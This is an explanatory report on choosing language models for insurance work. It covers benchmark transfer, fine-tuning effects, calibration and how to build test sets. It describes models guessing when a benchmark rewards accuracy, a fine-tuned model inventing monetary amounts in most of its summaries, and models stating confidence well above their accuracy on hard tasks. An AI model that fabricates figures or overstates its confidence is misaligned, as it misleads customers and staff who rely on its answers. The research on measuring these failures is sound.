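A large drop in rank can also reflect a small difference in score. Gemma 4 31B fell from fifth on the old leaderboard to fourteenth on the new questions, but its new score of 89.1% was only 1.9 points below that of GPT-4o in fourth place. The order of the models stayed fairly similar, but their scores changed and moved closer together. GPT-5 went from 83.9% to 92.9%, and Phi-4, a much weaker model, from 58.4% to 87.1%, so the gap between them shrank from 25.5 points to 5.8.

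The old leaderboard's hallucination score combines several tests, including SimpleQA, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and some predicted the new ranking much better than others. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, from −1 when one reverses the other to 1 when they are identical. It was 0.695 for SimpleQA and 0.653 for TriviaQA, both of which consist of plain factual questions, as the new exam did. For TruthfulQA it was 0.289, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

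Averaging tests of different things can hide the predictive value of some of them. aiXamine's overall safety score had almost no correlation with the new safety ranking (τ = −0.016). When Deniz and colleagues kept only the seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is what their new exam measured, τ rose to 0.670. A buyer should therefore look at the score for the component most similar to their own task rather than rely on the overall score.

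All this is transfer over a short distance, from one set of brief factual questions to another. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tried a longer one. They ranked 23 models on well-known benchmarks of common sense, and again on eight tasks that ought to need it, such as working out what a character in a story wrongly believes, or spotting that a remark is really a request. The average model moved between 5.65 and 7.26 places, depending on the benchmark and the scoring measure. For comparison, if one ranking of n models is a random shuffle of the other, the expected move is

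(n² − 1) / (3n)

which for 23 models is 7.65 places. The benchmarks did only somewhat better than a shuffle. At best, the top three on a benchmark and the top three on a task had about one model in common.

Rankings on WinoGrande, a benchmark in which models work out what an ambiguous word refers to, better predicted rankings on the false-belief task, with a correlation of 0.883. But when Gevers and Daelemans used WinoWhat, which paraphrases the same material, the correlation dropped to 0.351. Because rewording the benchmark can lower the correlation this much, the 0.883 is weak evidence of a general skill that would also help with insurance disputes.

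There are reasons to discount the more pessimistic figures. The eight tasks had between 31 and about 200 questions each. With 31 questions, a model that is right half the time has a standard error of 9 percentage points, which would reorder 23 models even if the benchmark predicted their true ability perfectly. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and the study measured which option a model preferred rather than what it would write to a customer. The study is good evidence that a benchmark and a task can share a label like "common sense" and still rank models differently, but weaker evidence that benchmarks usually predict task performance this poorly.

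### What the company adds to the model

Even if a public test ranked models perfectly for insurance questions, it would have tested only the model. The insurer deploys the model with a prompt, a store of policy documents, tools for looking up customers' records, and perhaps some extra training, and each of these can change the false-claim rate.

The difference in prompts is the easiest to overlook. *AA-Omniscience* tells models that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. If the insurer instructs the same model to give every customer a full and helpful reply, it may well guess more often.

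A model that can read the policy has less need to remember anything, but Artificial Analysis reasonably argues that a model has to know something about a subject to search it well. The launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, and a model that searches for "Multi Client Persistence". Similarly, a model might search an insurance policy for "burst pipe" and find nothing because the wording calls it "escape of water". So knowledge probably does help a system with documents, but a test without documents can't measure how much.

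Extra training can do the most damage. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, started with Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose model, and fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on examples of a particular kind of work. They used about 1,000 examples of financial writing. Then they had both versions summarise 240 financial texts, and counted the summaries that contained a sum of money found nowhere in the source. The rate went from 5.4% before fine-tuning to 82.5% after it. When they added training in financial knowledge and arithmetic, which one might expect to help, it reached 90.8%. (Their abstract gives 98%, but their detailed results don't support that.)

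The tuned model had learned the style of financial summaries, which includes figures. When the source text contained no amounts, the original model invented one in 0.8% of summaries and the tuned model in 96.7%. Some of these were stock phrases, such as "USD 3.3 billion", that recurred in summaries of unrelated texts. Li and Liu also tried tuning on 3,500 examples of the same financial writing, and the rate fell to 64.6%, though partly because the model got stuck repeating a sentence, which left less space for invented amounts.

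This is worrying for a buyer because the tuned model looked better in other ways. On a five-point automatic scale, its score rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for extracting risk factors. Only its summarising score fell, from 4.7 to 1.6. An insurer that tuned a model on its old claim summaries might be pleased that the output matched its house style and not notice that the repair estimates were made up.

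The jump may not always be this large. Li and Liu used one small model and mostly artificial training data, and a larger model with better data might stay as cautious as before. But no published score for the original Mistral-7B would have given any sign of the jump, and the same is true for any model that a company tunes itself.

### Rates from the developers' own users

Developers can measure false claims in real conversations, which seems much closer to what a buyer wants. In OpenAI's chart of ChatGPT production traffic, 4.8% of responses from the thinking version of GPT-5 had at least one major incorrect claim. On the original *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions (81% of the 61% it didn't answer correctly).

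So one model family has two rates, one ten times the other, and both can be right. One was measured on the varied questions ChatGPT's users ask, many of them easy, and the model could browse the web. *AA-Omniscience* uses questions chosen for their difficulty and allows no tools. Neither rate is a sensible guess for the insurer, because its customers ask narrower questions than ChatGPT's users do and the answers depend on documents that aren't on the web.

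Samples of real traffic can also be biased. OpenAI's system card, for example, compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Such conversations are useful for finding mistakes, but they aren't a representative sample, so an error rate measured on them is a poor guide to ordinary use. If the flagged answers came from an older model, the comparison also favours the newer one, because the sample consists of questions the older one got wrong. Flagging also misses errors that nobody notices, which in insurance may be the expensive ones.

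### Using benchmarks for a shortlist

Public tests are still useful for cutting twenty candidate models to a handful, provided the test uses the same kind of question as your task. The SSP-Bench result suggests that the best models on such a test will probably be among the best at the task. The test results aren't enough, though, to decide whether any of those models is safe to release.

The insurer can improve its odds by choosing tests that look like its own work. *AA-Omniscience* is not the closest match for any of its three task types. Artificial Analysis runs several others that come nearer:

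| The insurer's task type | A closer published test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy questions | τ³-Banking | Help a bank's customers by searching a large store of documents and using tools |
| Summaries of claim files | MLCR-AA | Answer questions that draw on long, scattered medical records, as people who review insurance claims do |
| Disputed claims | Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | Produce legal work from source documents, with no credit for a task if the result contains a material hallucination |

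These still don't give a false-claim rate. In MLCR-AA, for example, an answer passes only if a majority of three judging models find it complete and free of contradictions with the record, so an answer can fail for leaving something out as well as for making something up. The test also has only 60 questions, according to Artificial Analysis, which is too few to tell two good models apart, though enough to identify a bad one.

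A test like this is therefore better for ruling models out than for picking the best one. The insurer might drop the models that are far behind and keep any that are within a few points of the leader. The shortlist should be longer when the test is less like the job. With tests as remote as those of Gevers and Daelemans, a shortlist of three would usually have left out most of the three best models for the task. The insurer should also note the exact settings behind each score. Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 on *AA-Omniscience* at its highest effort setting and 64 two settings down, and a company that tests the expensive setting but deploys the cheaper one hasn't tested the setup it will use.

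### The study that would settle it

The studies above all compare one artificial test with another. A better study could directly measure how well benchmarks shortlist models for real work. It would recruit, say, 30 companies with different task types, and collect 300 past cases from each with carefully checked answers. It would then run the same 20 models on every company's cases, with that company's own prompt, documents and tools, and count the false claims. Before seeing any results, the researchers would write down which public test they expected to predict the results for each task type, so that they couldn't afterwards pick whichever test happened to match.

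Before any rank correlation, the researchers should report how much a buyer's error rate rises if it tests only a shortlist from the public ranking. Suppose the insurer tests only the top three of the twenty models. If the best of those three is wrong on 7.5% of policy questions and the best of all twenty on 7%, the difference is only half a percentage point, and it hardly matters if the better model ranked eleventh on the benchmark. If the figures are 12% and 7%, the shortlist has failed. So that lucky scores don't bias the comparison, the researchers should choose each company's best shortlisted model and best overall model on one half of its cases, then compare their error rates on the other half.

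Benchmarks would also have to be a better way to choose models than a simpler rule, such as taking the newest large model from each of three big developers, and that may be hard. When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for a model's size, its family and its scores on unrelated benchmarks, none of the correlations between common-sense benchmarks and tasks remained statistically significant. With only 23 models, they could easily have missed a real effect. But the benchmarks may also have mostly measured general ability, which a buyer can often guess from a model's price.

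Finally, the researchers would need to test each system in stages, first the model alone, then with the documents, then with any fine-tuning. That would show at which stage the public ranking stops predicting the ranking on the user's own tasks. The obstacle is that somebody has to check every response for false claims, and even without the stages, 20 models on 30 sets of 300 cases would produce 180,000 responses.

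## Whether more capable models are better calibrated

Larger models tend to be better calibrated than smaller ones, but the insurer can't simply buy the most capable model on its shortlist and trust its confidence figures. Developers train and select models largely for accuracy, which rewards guessing, and some kinds of training make a model both more accurate and more overconfident.

### Why models guess

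In the paper behind *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's Adam Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Suppose the model has a probability q of being right if it answers. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, its expected score is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

if it answers, and 0 if it abstains. Answering is better whenever q is above zero. Even a wild guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" has none.

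Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". (The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit.) A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests, or releases whichever version scores highest, will tend to end up with a model that guesses.

OpenAI illustrates this with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

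| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Right, as a share of attempted answers | 24% | 46% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini. On 1,000 questions, o4-mini would give 20 more right answers and 490 more wrong ones. If the models differed only in how often they guess, about 4% of those 510 extra answers would be right. The models differ in other ways too, so that figure is rough, but it suggests that gpt-5-thinking-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

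This explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not why they overstate their confidence. A student who guesses on an exam gets the same mark whether or not they write "this is a guess" in the margin. To explain overconfidence, we need to look at how training changes a model's probabilities and the way it expresses them in words.

### What training does to confidence

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and the result is called a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

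Pretraining tends to produce good calibration because miscalibration makes predictions worse. The training process penalises the model by −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a base model gives 70% to its preferred answer on a set of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. If we treat every other answer as a single alternative, its average penalty is

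−0.6 × ln(0.7) − 0.4 × ln(0.3) ≈ 0.696

If the model lowered the 70% to 60%, the penalty would fall to 0.673. A model that can easily make this correction should learn it during pretraining.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether this holds for the meaning of an answer as well as for single tokens. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, so by this measure a model doesn't have to be large to be well calibrated.

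Calibration became unreliable after post-training, and also when base models reasoned step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation for the effect of reasoning is that a model can adjust the probability of an answer only if it can estimate, at the start of its response, how likely it is to give that answer. It may not be able to do this if it still has to work the problem out.

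OpenAI saw the same change in GPT-4 in 2023. The model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the GPT-4 report as a notable exception, having found nothing on this in nine more recent reports. They describe their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Still, a buyer is unlikely to learn from a developer's report how post-training changed a model's calibration.

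In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how confidence changed as they trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on mathematics problems, rewarding only right answers. The model's average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 88% to above 98%. A version of ECE that counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 31.2 to 36.2 percentage points. The training made the model better at mathematics, but its confidence grew faster than its accuracy. The reward encourages this because it is highest when the model puts all its probability on answers that are marked right.

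Training can also affect how confident a model sounds. Developers often guide reinforcement learning with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier research in which reward models tended to favour confident responses, right or wrong.

A capable model does not have to be overconfident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards on three small models. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence, while rewards based on the Brier score produced good calibration. Ma and colleagues found that some earlier methods of this kind reduced accuracy, so they rewarded the answer and the stated confidence separately. This cut Qwen3-8B's average ECE on five mathematics benchmarks from 43.5 points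 to 12.8, and raised accuracy as much as ordinary reinforcement learning did. A developer can therefore train for both accuracy and calibration, but the insurer can't tell from a model's accuracy score whether its developer did.

### When accuracy catches up with confidence

A model's calibration can also improve without its confidence becoming any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time, its ECE is 30 points. If a newer version is right 85% of the time with the same stated confidence, its ECE is only 5 points. But its confidence still can't help find its errors, because it is the same for every answer. And if the insurer gives the new version disputed claims on which it is right only 60% of the time, its ECE on those claims is 30 points again.

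Small models seem to improve in much the same way. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Larger models hedged no more than smaller ones, but had lower ECE because their accuracy was closer to that level. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), reinforcement learning slightly reduced ECE, but only because it raised accuracy. Further training of Qwen3 models on examples that included their own correct answers brought average ECE down to 3.4 points, compared with 13.5 after reinforcement learning.

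The study of small models also shows that how much correction a model's confidence needs can depend heavily on the task. It found the "temperature" that best corrected each model's confidence, where 1 means no change and higher values pull confidence towards the middle. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Dividing the log-odds of a stated 90% by those temperatures gives 91% and 56%.

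### Fifteen models on the same questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude from *ConfidenceBench* that accuracy and calibration diverge substantially. Five of their 15 models did worse than the random guesser who states 25% confidence, which sounds damning but is partly a quirk of the Brier score.

Take Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right on 69.4% of the questions. If it had stated 69.4% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall, and its Brier score would have been 0.694 × 0.306 = 0.212. That is still worse than the guesser's 0.1875. The guesser scores well because wrong answers are easy to predict when three guesses in four are wrong. It makes more sense to compare each model with the score it would have got by always stating its own average accuracy:

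| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than using the same confidence figure for every answer would have. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did about the same or slightly worse, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse.

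In the published scores, the more accurate models were mostly better calibrated too. If we rank the 15 models from best to worst on accuracy and on Brier score, the rank correlation is 0.91. Some of that is automatic, because accuracy feeds into the Brier score, but ranking by ECE instead still gives 0.81. Within each generation, the larger model had the better Brier score. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models, despite being newer.

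This correlation is less useful to the insurer than it seems, because the insurer's shortlist will mostly contain models of similar accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 69.4% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0%, but their ECEs were 19.8 and 9.6 points. Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate than either, at 74.5%, but its ECE was between theirs, at 14.1 points. A correlation across all the models can easily come from the difference between good and bad models, and it wouldn't help anyone choose among these three.

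The questions are also unlike anything an insurance customer would ask. A quarter of them asked for things no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Another quarter asked for a specific word from a well-known text. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models stated a sensible confidence of about 25%, but were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was also slightly underconfident on those questions, but severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and the word lookups.

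### Why hard tasks produce overconfidence

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But that 9-point average hides large differences between tasks, as two of the models show:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4: confidence / accuracy | Difference | o3: confidence / accuracy | Difference |
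|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading passages from the SAT | 83% / 99% | −16 | 76% / 98% | −22 |
| Science trivia | 92% / 97% | −5 | 83% / 98% | −15 |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% / 84% | +8 | 83% / 86% | −3 |
| Logic puzzles from the LSAT | 71% / 45% | +26 | 82% / 97% | −15 |
| Rating answers supplied by the researchers | 96% / 52% | +44 | 54% / 52% | +2 |

Which of the two models is better calibrated depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4 is better on science trivia, with an ECE of 5 points against o3's 15, but o3 is better on the supplied answers, with 2 points against 45. The logic puzzles were easy for o3 and hard for Claude Sonnet 4, so o3 was underconfident on them and Claude Sonnet 4 was overconfident.

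For the last row, the researchers gave the model an answer, told it the answer was its own, and asked how likely it was to be right. About half of the answers were false. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, so this set-up may have inflated confidence. The logic row is also less reliable than the others because only 86 logic puzzles remained after the researchers removed unusable responses.

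Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard tasks and often underconfident on easy ones. They call this the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and moves less than accuracy does. Accuracy falls much more than confidence when a task gets harder, which leaves people overconfident, and rises past confidence when the task gets easier.

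The differences between these question sets don't prove that models have the same problem, because logic puzzles and science trivia differ in many ways besides difficulty. And if we call a test hard because the model did badly on it, some of the apparent effect may be luck, since an unlucky run makes the test look harder and the model look more overconfident.

Michael and colleagues therefore built a test called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. It works like this:

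1. The researchers give the model a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, and ask it to guess the age at which the person will die.
2. The model also states how likely its guess is to be within a certain number of years of the truth, which may be 1, 5, 10 or 20.
3. The researchers use US life tables to calculate the true probability, and compare it with the model's figure.

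For someone who has reached age a, the probability that a guess of k is within r years of the truth is

Σ P(alive at age i, given alive at a) × P(dies at age i, given alive at i), summed from i = k − r to k + r

The test doesn't depend on whether any particular person died at the guessed age. Even the best possible guesses would be within the required range only 56.8% of the time on average.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points between the hardest and easiest questions, but confidence rose by only 46. If confidence followed a straight line between those two results, it would equal the true probability at about 66%, and the models would be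 overconfident on harder tasks and underconfident on easier ones.

That 66% is an average over 11 models on one odd task, so the insurer shouldn't expect the same crossover on its own tasks. But if the pattern held, the same model could be underconfident on renewal dates and send staff questions it had answered correctly, while being overconfident on disputed claims and settling cases it should have passed on. If the insurer measured overconfidence on a mixture of the two, the errors could cancel and the model would look well calibrated. Calibration therefore depends on both the model and the task, and a figure for the model alone has little meaning.

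### The case for capability

LifeEval also provides some of the best evidence that more capable models are better at judging their own answers. It tested five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and six ordinary chat models. The reasoning models had an average ECE of 3.7 points, against 15.0 for the chat models. This difference must come from the models' confidence, because the two groups were about equally accurate, with an average chance of being right of 54.2% for the reasoning models and 52.8% for the chat models.

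Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model check for this, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation for the reasoning models' better calibration. Claude Sonnet 3.7, also a reasoning model, showed strong evidence of it in only one response. On the responses with no sign of memorisation, its ECE was still 3.7 points, compared with 27.0 for Claude Haiku 3, a chat model. These two models differ in size and age as well as in reasoning, so we can't say which of these caused the gap.

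Other studies find a smaller benefit, or one that depends on how confidence is measured. According to *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier research repeatedly found larger models to be better calibrated. Its own tests of how confidence responds to changes in wording found a mild improvement with size, which varied between models and methods. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models to estimate quantities and give a range that should contain the truth 95% of the time. Larger models made better estimates, while extra reasoning didn't reliably help. But no model's ranges contained the truth more than 44% of the time at any level of reasoning effort, so even the better models were badly overconfident.

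*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It measured confidence by how often a model repeated its own answer. On hard science questions, gpt-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time, and that answer was right for 48% of the questions. The smaller, cheaper gpt-4.1-mini gave its most common answer 82% of the time, and that answer was right for 52%. Repetition therefore isn't proof that an answer is right, but the result doesn't quite show that capability harms calibration, because the larger model was no more capable on these questions.

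### Two years of agent releases

All of these studies compare models on questions with short answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents changed over 24 months of releases. The Princeton team tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the team used only the 26 tasks with verified answer keys. Each agent attempted every task five times and rated its confidence when it finished.

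Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The team's reliability score averages how consistent an agent is between runs, how well it handles faults and rewording, and how well its confidence predicts success. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models on both benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. But the models' ability to tell their successes from their failures, measured by AUROC, generally improved only on τ-bench. On GAIA it did not noticeably improve, and it got worse for some of the newest models. We would see this pattern if accuracy had risen while confidence stayed high, although the study doesn't test that explanation.

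The difference matters to the insurer because better calibration alone doesn't let it use the model's confidence to choose which verdicts go to staff. The τ-bench result is somewhat encouraging for customer service work, but 26 tasks about airline bookings are weak evidence about insurance, and Rabanser and colleagues tried only one agent design on each benchmark.

They also found that larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can approach a task in more ways. If the insurer's model gives different answers about the same burst pipe on Monday and Tuesday, its stated confidence on either day is harder to interpret.

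### What a capability score tells the insurer

Newer models have replaced most of the ones in these studies. *ConfidenceBench* tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and the LifeEval results come from even older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. By November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) was testing Claude Opus 5.5 and the Gemini 4 family, and none of the studies above gives calibration results for those models. The old rankings are therefore no guide to which model to choose now. The hard-easy effect is more likely to persist, because it has a simple cause and appears in people too, but it still needs checking on current models.

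In the newest study, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), models were given a folder of invented finance and insurance documents and asked 41 questions about them, three times each. When the folder included irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5 had similar accuracy, at 78.9% and 77.9%. But GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 97.7%, about 19 points above its accuracy. On the answers for which Fable 5 gave a confidence figure, its confidence averaged 88.2% and its accuracy was 80.5%, a gap of about 8 points.

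The test is small, and both models now have successors. Sánchez also found that the automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong because of details such as date formats, which makes both models look more overconfident than they were. Still, the test is close to the choice the insurer faces, because it compared two leading models on documents like the insurer's. Their accuracy was similar, and the accuracy figures would not have shown the difference in confidence.

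So the insurer can expect a much more capable model to be better calibrated. A model that scores 80% on a relevant test will probably be better calibrated on similar questions than one that scores 55%. A gap of two or three points is too small to support that prediction. A high score also doesn't show that a model will abstain when it would otherwise have to guess. On *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, but two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates of guessing.

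The insurer should be most suspicious of confidence figures on the tasks its model does worst, probably disputed claims, where wrong answers also cost the most. If it can test calibration on only one type of task, it should choose disputed claims, and it shouldn't be reassured by good results on renewal dates.

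## How to build a test set from your own work, and how large it must be

To measure false claims or overconfidence on its own work, the insurer can probably check hundreds of responses, but not many thousands. People usually object that a test this small can't show anything. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for analysing model tests, warns that even on a few thousand questions a 2-point gap between two models is often noise.

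But noise matters less for judging whether a rate is tolerable than for ranking close competitors, and a low rate is easier to measure precisely. With 400 responses, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points if half of them contain a false claim, but only 0.85 points if 3% do. A public test so hard that models fail half of it would need about 3,400 questions to reach the same precision. The company's size matters much less than how the insurer chooses the 400 requests, because a random sample of 400 gives almost the same precision for ten million requests as for 20,000.

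### Dividing the work into task types

The insurer can start with its three task types, but requests within each type may have very different error rates. It can divide each type further by content, difficulty and how serious an error would be.

A test set should match your real requests in language and form as well as subject. In February 2026, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI asked six chatbots 150 multiple-choice questions a day about that day's BBC news. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that the best three chatbots were right 94% to 96% of the time, but that chatbots did worse in Hindi and when a question's premise was slightly wrong.

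Images can affect accuracy as much as language does. *Humanity's First Exam*, a test by Google researchers, has sets of four closely related questions that most people find easy. The nine best models were consistently right on 83% to 97% of the text-only sets, but on 64% to 89% of the sets with images. If some of its claim files contain photographs and scanned forms, the insurer should measure those separately from typed files.

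Difficulty is harder to judge in advance, because what is hard for a clerk may be easy for a model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models tended to do best on the kinds of question that people did worst on (a rank correlation of −0.64 over 19 kinds). NIST's *New Report* summarises a study of 22 models in which question writers' difficulty labels for a set of science questions also had little relation to how hard they were for the models. The insurer could try 50 requests of each suspected type and count the errors in each, rather than ask staff which requests are difficult.

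The harm a wrong answer could do is the easiest factor to judge. "When does my policy renew?" and "Am I covered if the house stands empty for two months?" are both policy questions, but a wrong answer to the second could leave a family uninsured for a fire.

Each task type measured separately needs its own sample. Six types with 400 responses each make 2,400 responses, which take 200 hours to check at five minutes each. Measuring two types separately is worth the extra time only if the company would act differently on the two rates, for instance by letting the model answer one type on its own and sending the other to a clerk.

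### Drawing the sample

Within each type, the insurer should list a full year of past requests, since some are seasonal, such as those about pipes bursting in winter, and use a random number generator to pick from the list. Staff shouldn't choose the cases themselves, since they remember the strange ones, or take them from the complaints file. If 50 customers asked the same question, all 50 requests should stay on the list so that the rate reflects how often customers ask it.

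Someone then has to write reference answers. Ideally, two people do this separately and a third settles disagreements. This takes longer than it sounds. *Humanity's First Exam* had 251 sets of questions that people could reliably solve, but an audit removed 115 of them for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and grading problems. The insurer should correct faulty reference answers but keep ambiguous requests, because real customers will send them too. For these, the reference can list several acceptable responses, including a request for more detail.

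A random sample will contain few unusual cases. If 2% of policy questions concern rare matters, such as a policyholder who has died, a sample of 400 will contain about eight of them. The model may also do worst on these questions. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reported that when the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, compared chatbots' answers with official sources, the quality of the answers varied particularly for specialised or less common queries. The chatbots also rarely admitted not knowing an answer.

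So the insurer should collect rare cases on purpose, along with questions that its documents can't answer and questions with a false premise ("Since I'm covered for floods, when will you pay?"). For summaries, it needs claim files with missing information, because Li and Liu's fine-tuned model invented amounts most often when the source text contained none.

These added cases must stay out of the ordinary sample, and the insurer needs to know how common they are. Suppose staff sort 1,000 random policy questions and find 20 rare ones and 10 with no answer in the documents. The test might then give these results:

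| Group | Share of real requests | Responses tested | With a false claim | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 400 | 12 | 3.0% |
| Rare | 2% | 100 | 15 | 15.0% |
| Unanswerable | 1% | 100 | 20 | 20.0% |

The overall rate weights each group by its share of real requests:

0.97 × 3.0% + 0.02 × 15.0% + 0.01 × 20.0% = 3.4%

Adding up the columns without weighting them would give 47 false responses in 600, or 7.8%. This is more than twice the weighted rate only because the insurer deliberately oversampled rare and unanswerable questions. Those two groups add 0.5 percentage points to the weighted rate, but the insurer may still decide to send such questions to a clerk because of the rates of false responses within each group.

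### Removing personal data

Past requests contain names, addresses, bank details and sometimes medical histories. The insurer should remove these before testers or an outside supplier see the cases. Blanking them out can change what the model does, so it is better to replace each detail with an invented one of the same kind. The same replacement should be used throughout the file, because otherwise one policyholder may look like two people.

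Whether a customer reported a loss in time depends on the gap between two dates. Moving every date in a file by the same number of days preserves that gap, but the loss must not move past a change in the policy wording. The invented details also have to go into a test copy of the customer database, or the model's lookups will fail. Someone then has to read the result, because a phrase like "the fire at the mayor's house" identifies the customer without naming anyone.

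### Running the whole system

The test should use the same prompt, documents, search, tools and settings that customers will get, because small differences can affect the results. The Open Data Institute found that models gave shorter and less accurate answers when it supplied examples to follow, a technique many companies use hoping to improve answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was consistently right on 67.6% of the question sets at its highest effort setting and 35.3% at low effort.

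Customer records change, so the test database has to show each record as it was when the customer asked. Lookups in the test should fail about as often as they do in real use. If a question came mid-conversation, the model needs the earlier messages, though these will include a clerk's replies rather than its own.

The insurer can find out how much one component matters by running the same questions with and without it. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) describes such a design, which repeats the same prompts under different search conditions and over several runs.

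### Holding back a part

Staff will want to use the test results to improve the prompt, and then the test stops being a fair measure. If ten versions of the prompt all had a true false-claim rate of 3%, and their results varied independently, the best of the ten would on average show only about seven errors in 400, or 1.8%. (The versions would answer the same questions, so their errors would overlap and the effect would be somewhat smaller.)

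The insurer therefore needs two sets of cases, one for tuning the system and one that nobody looks at until the system is final. If it wants to base its release decision on 400 responses, all 400 have to come from the second set. If it later changes the prompt in response to those 400, they become part of the tuning set, and it needs new ones for the next decision. Cases about the same claim file should all go into the same set.

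The supplier shouldn't train on the held-back questions either, so the insurer should check that its contract prevents this before sending them. Google keeps 432 of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* private. Organisations can offer their own data to NIST's new evaluation programme. PYMNTS reports that NIST will then test leading models on it and share the comparison. The results could help the insurer shortlist models, but the tests wouldn't use its prompt and tools.

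### When there is no past traffic

A new service has no log to sample from, but the company may have similar records, such as emails to clerks, notes of phone calls or searches on its website. It can also ask staff who don't know the policy wording to play customers for a week. It should use synthetic requests, which a person or a model invents from the policy documents, only to fill the gaps that these sources leave.

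Synthetic requests tend to be too easy. A question written from a clause always has an answer in the documents, and it tends to use the clause's vocabulary, which makes the right page easier to find. Real customers use their own words, leave out the policy type and ask two things at once. Synthetic requests also don't show how often customers ask each question, so the insurer can't work out the weights from them.

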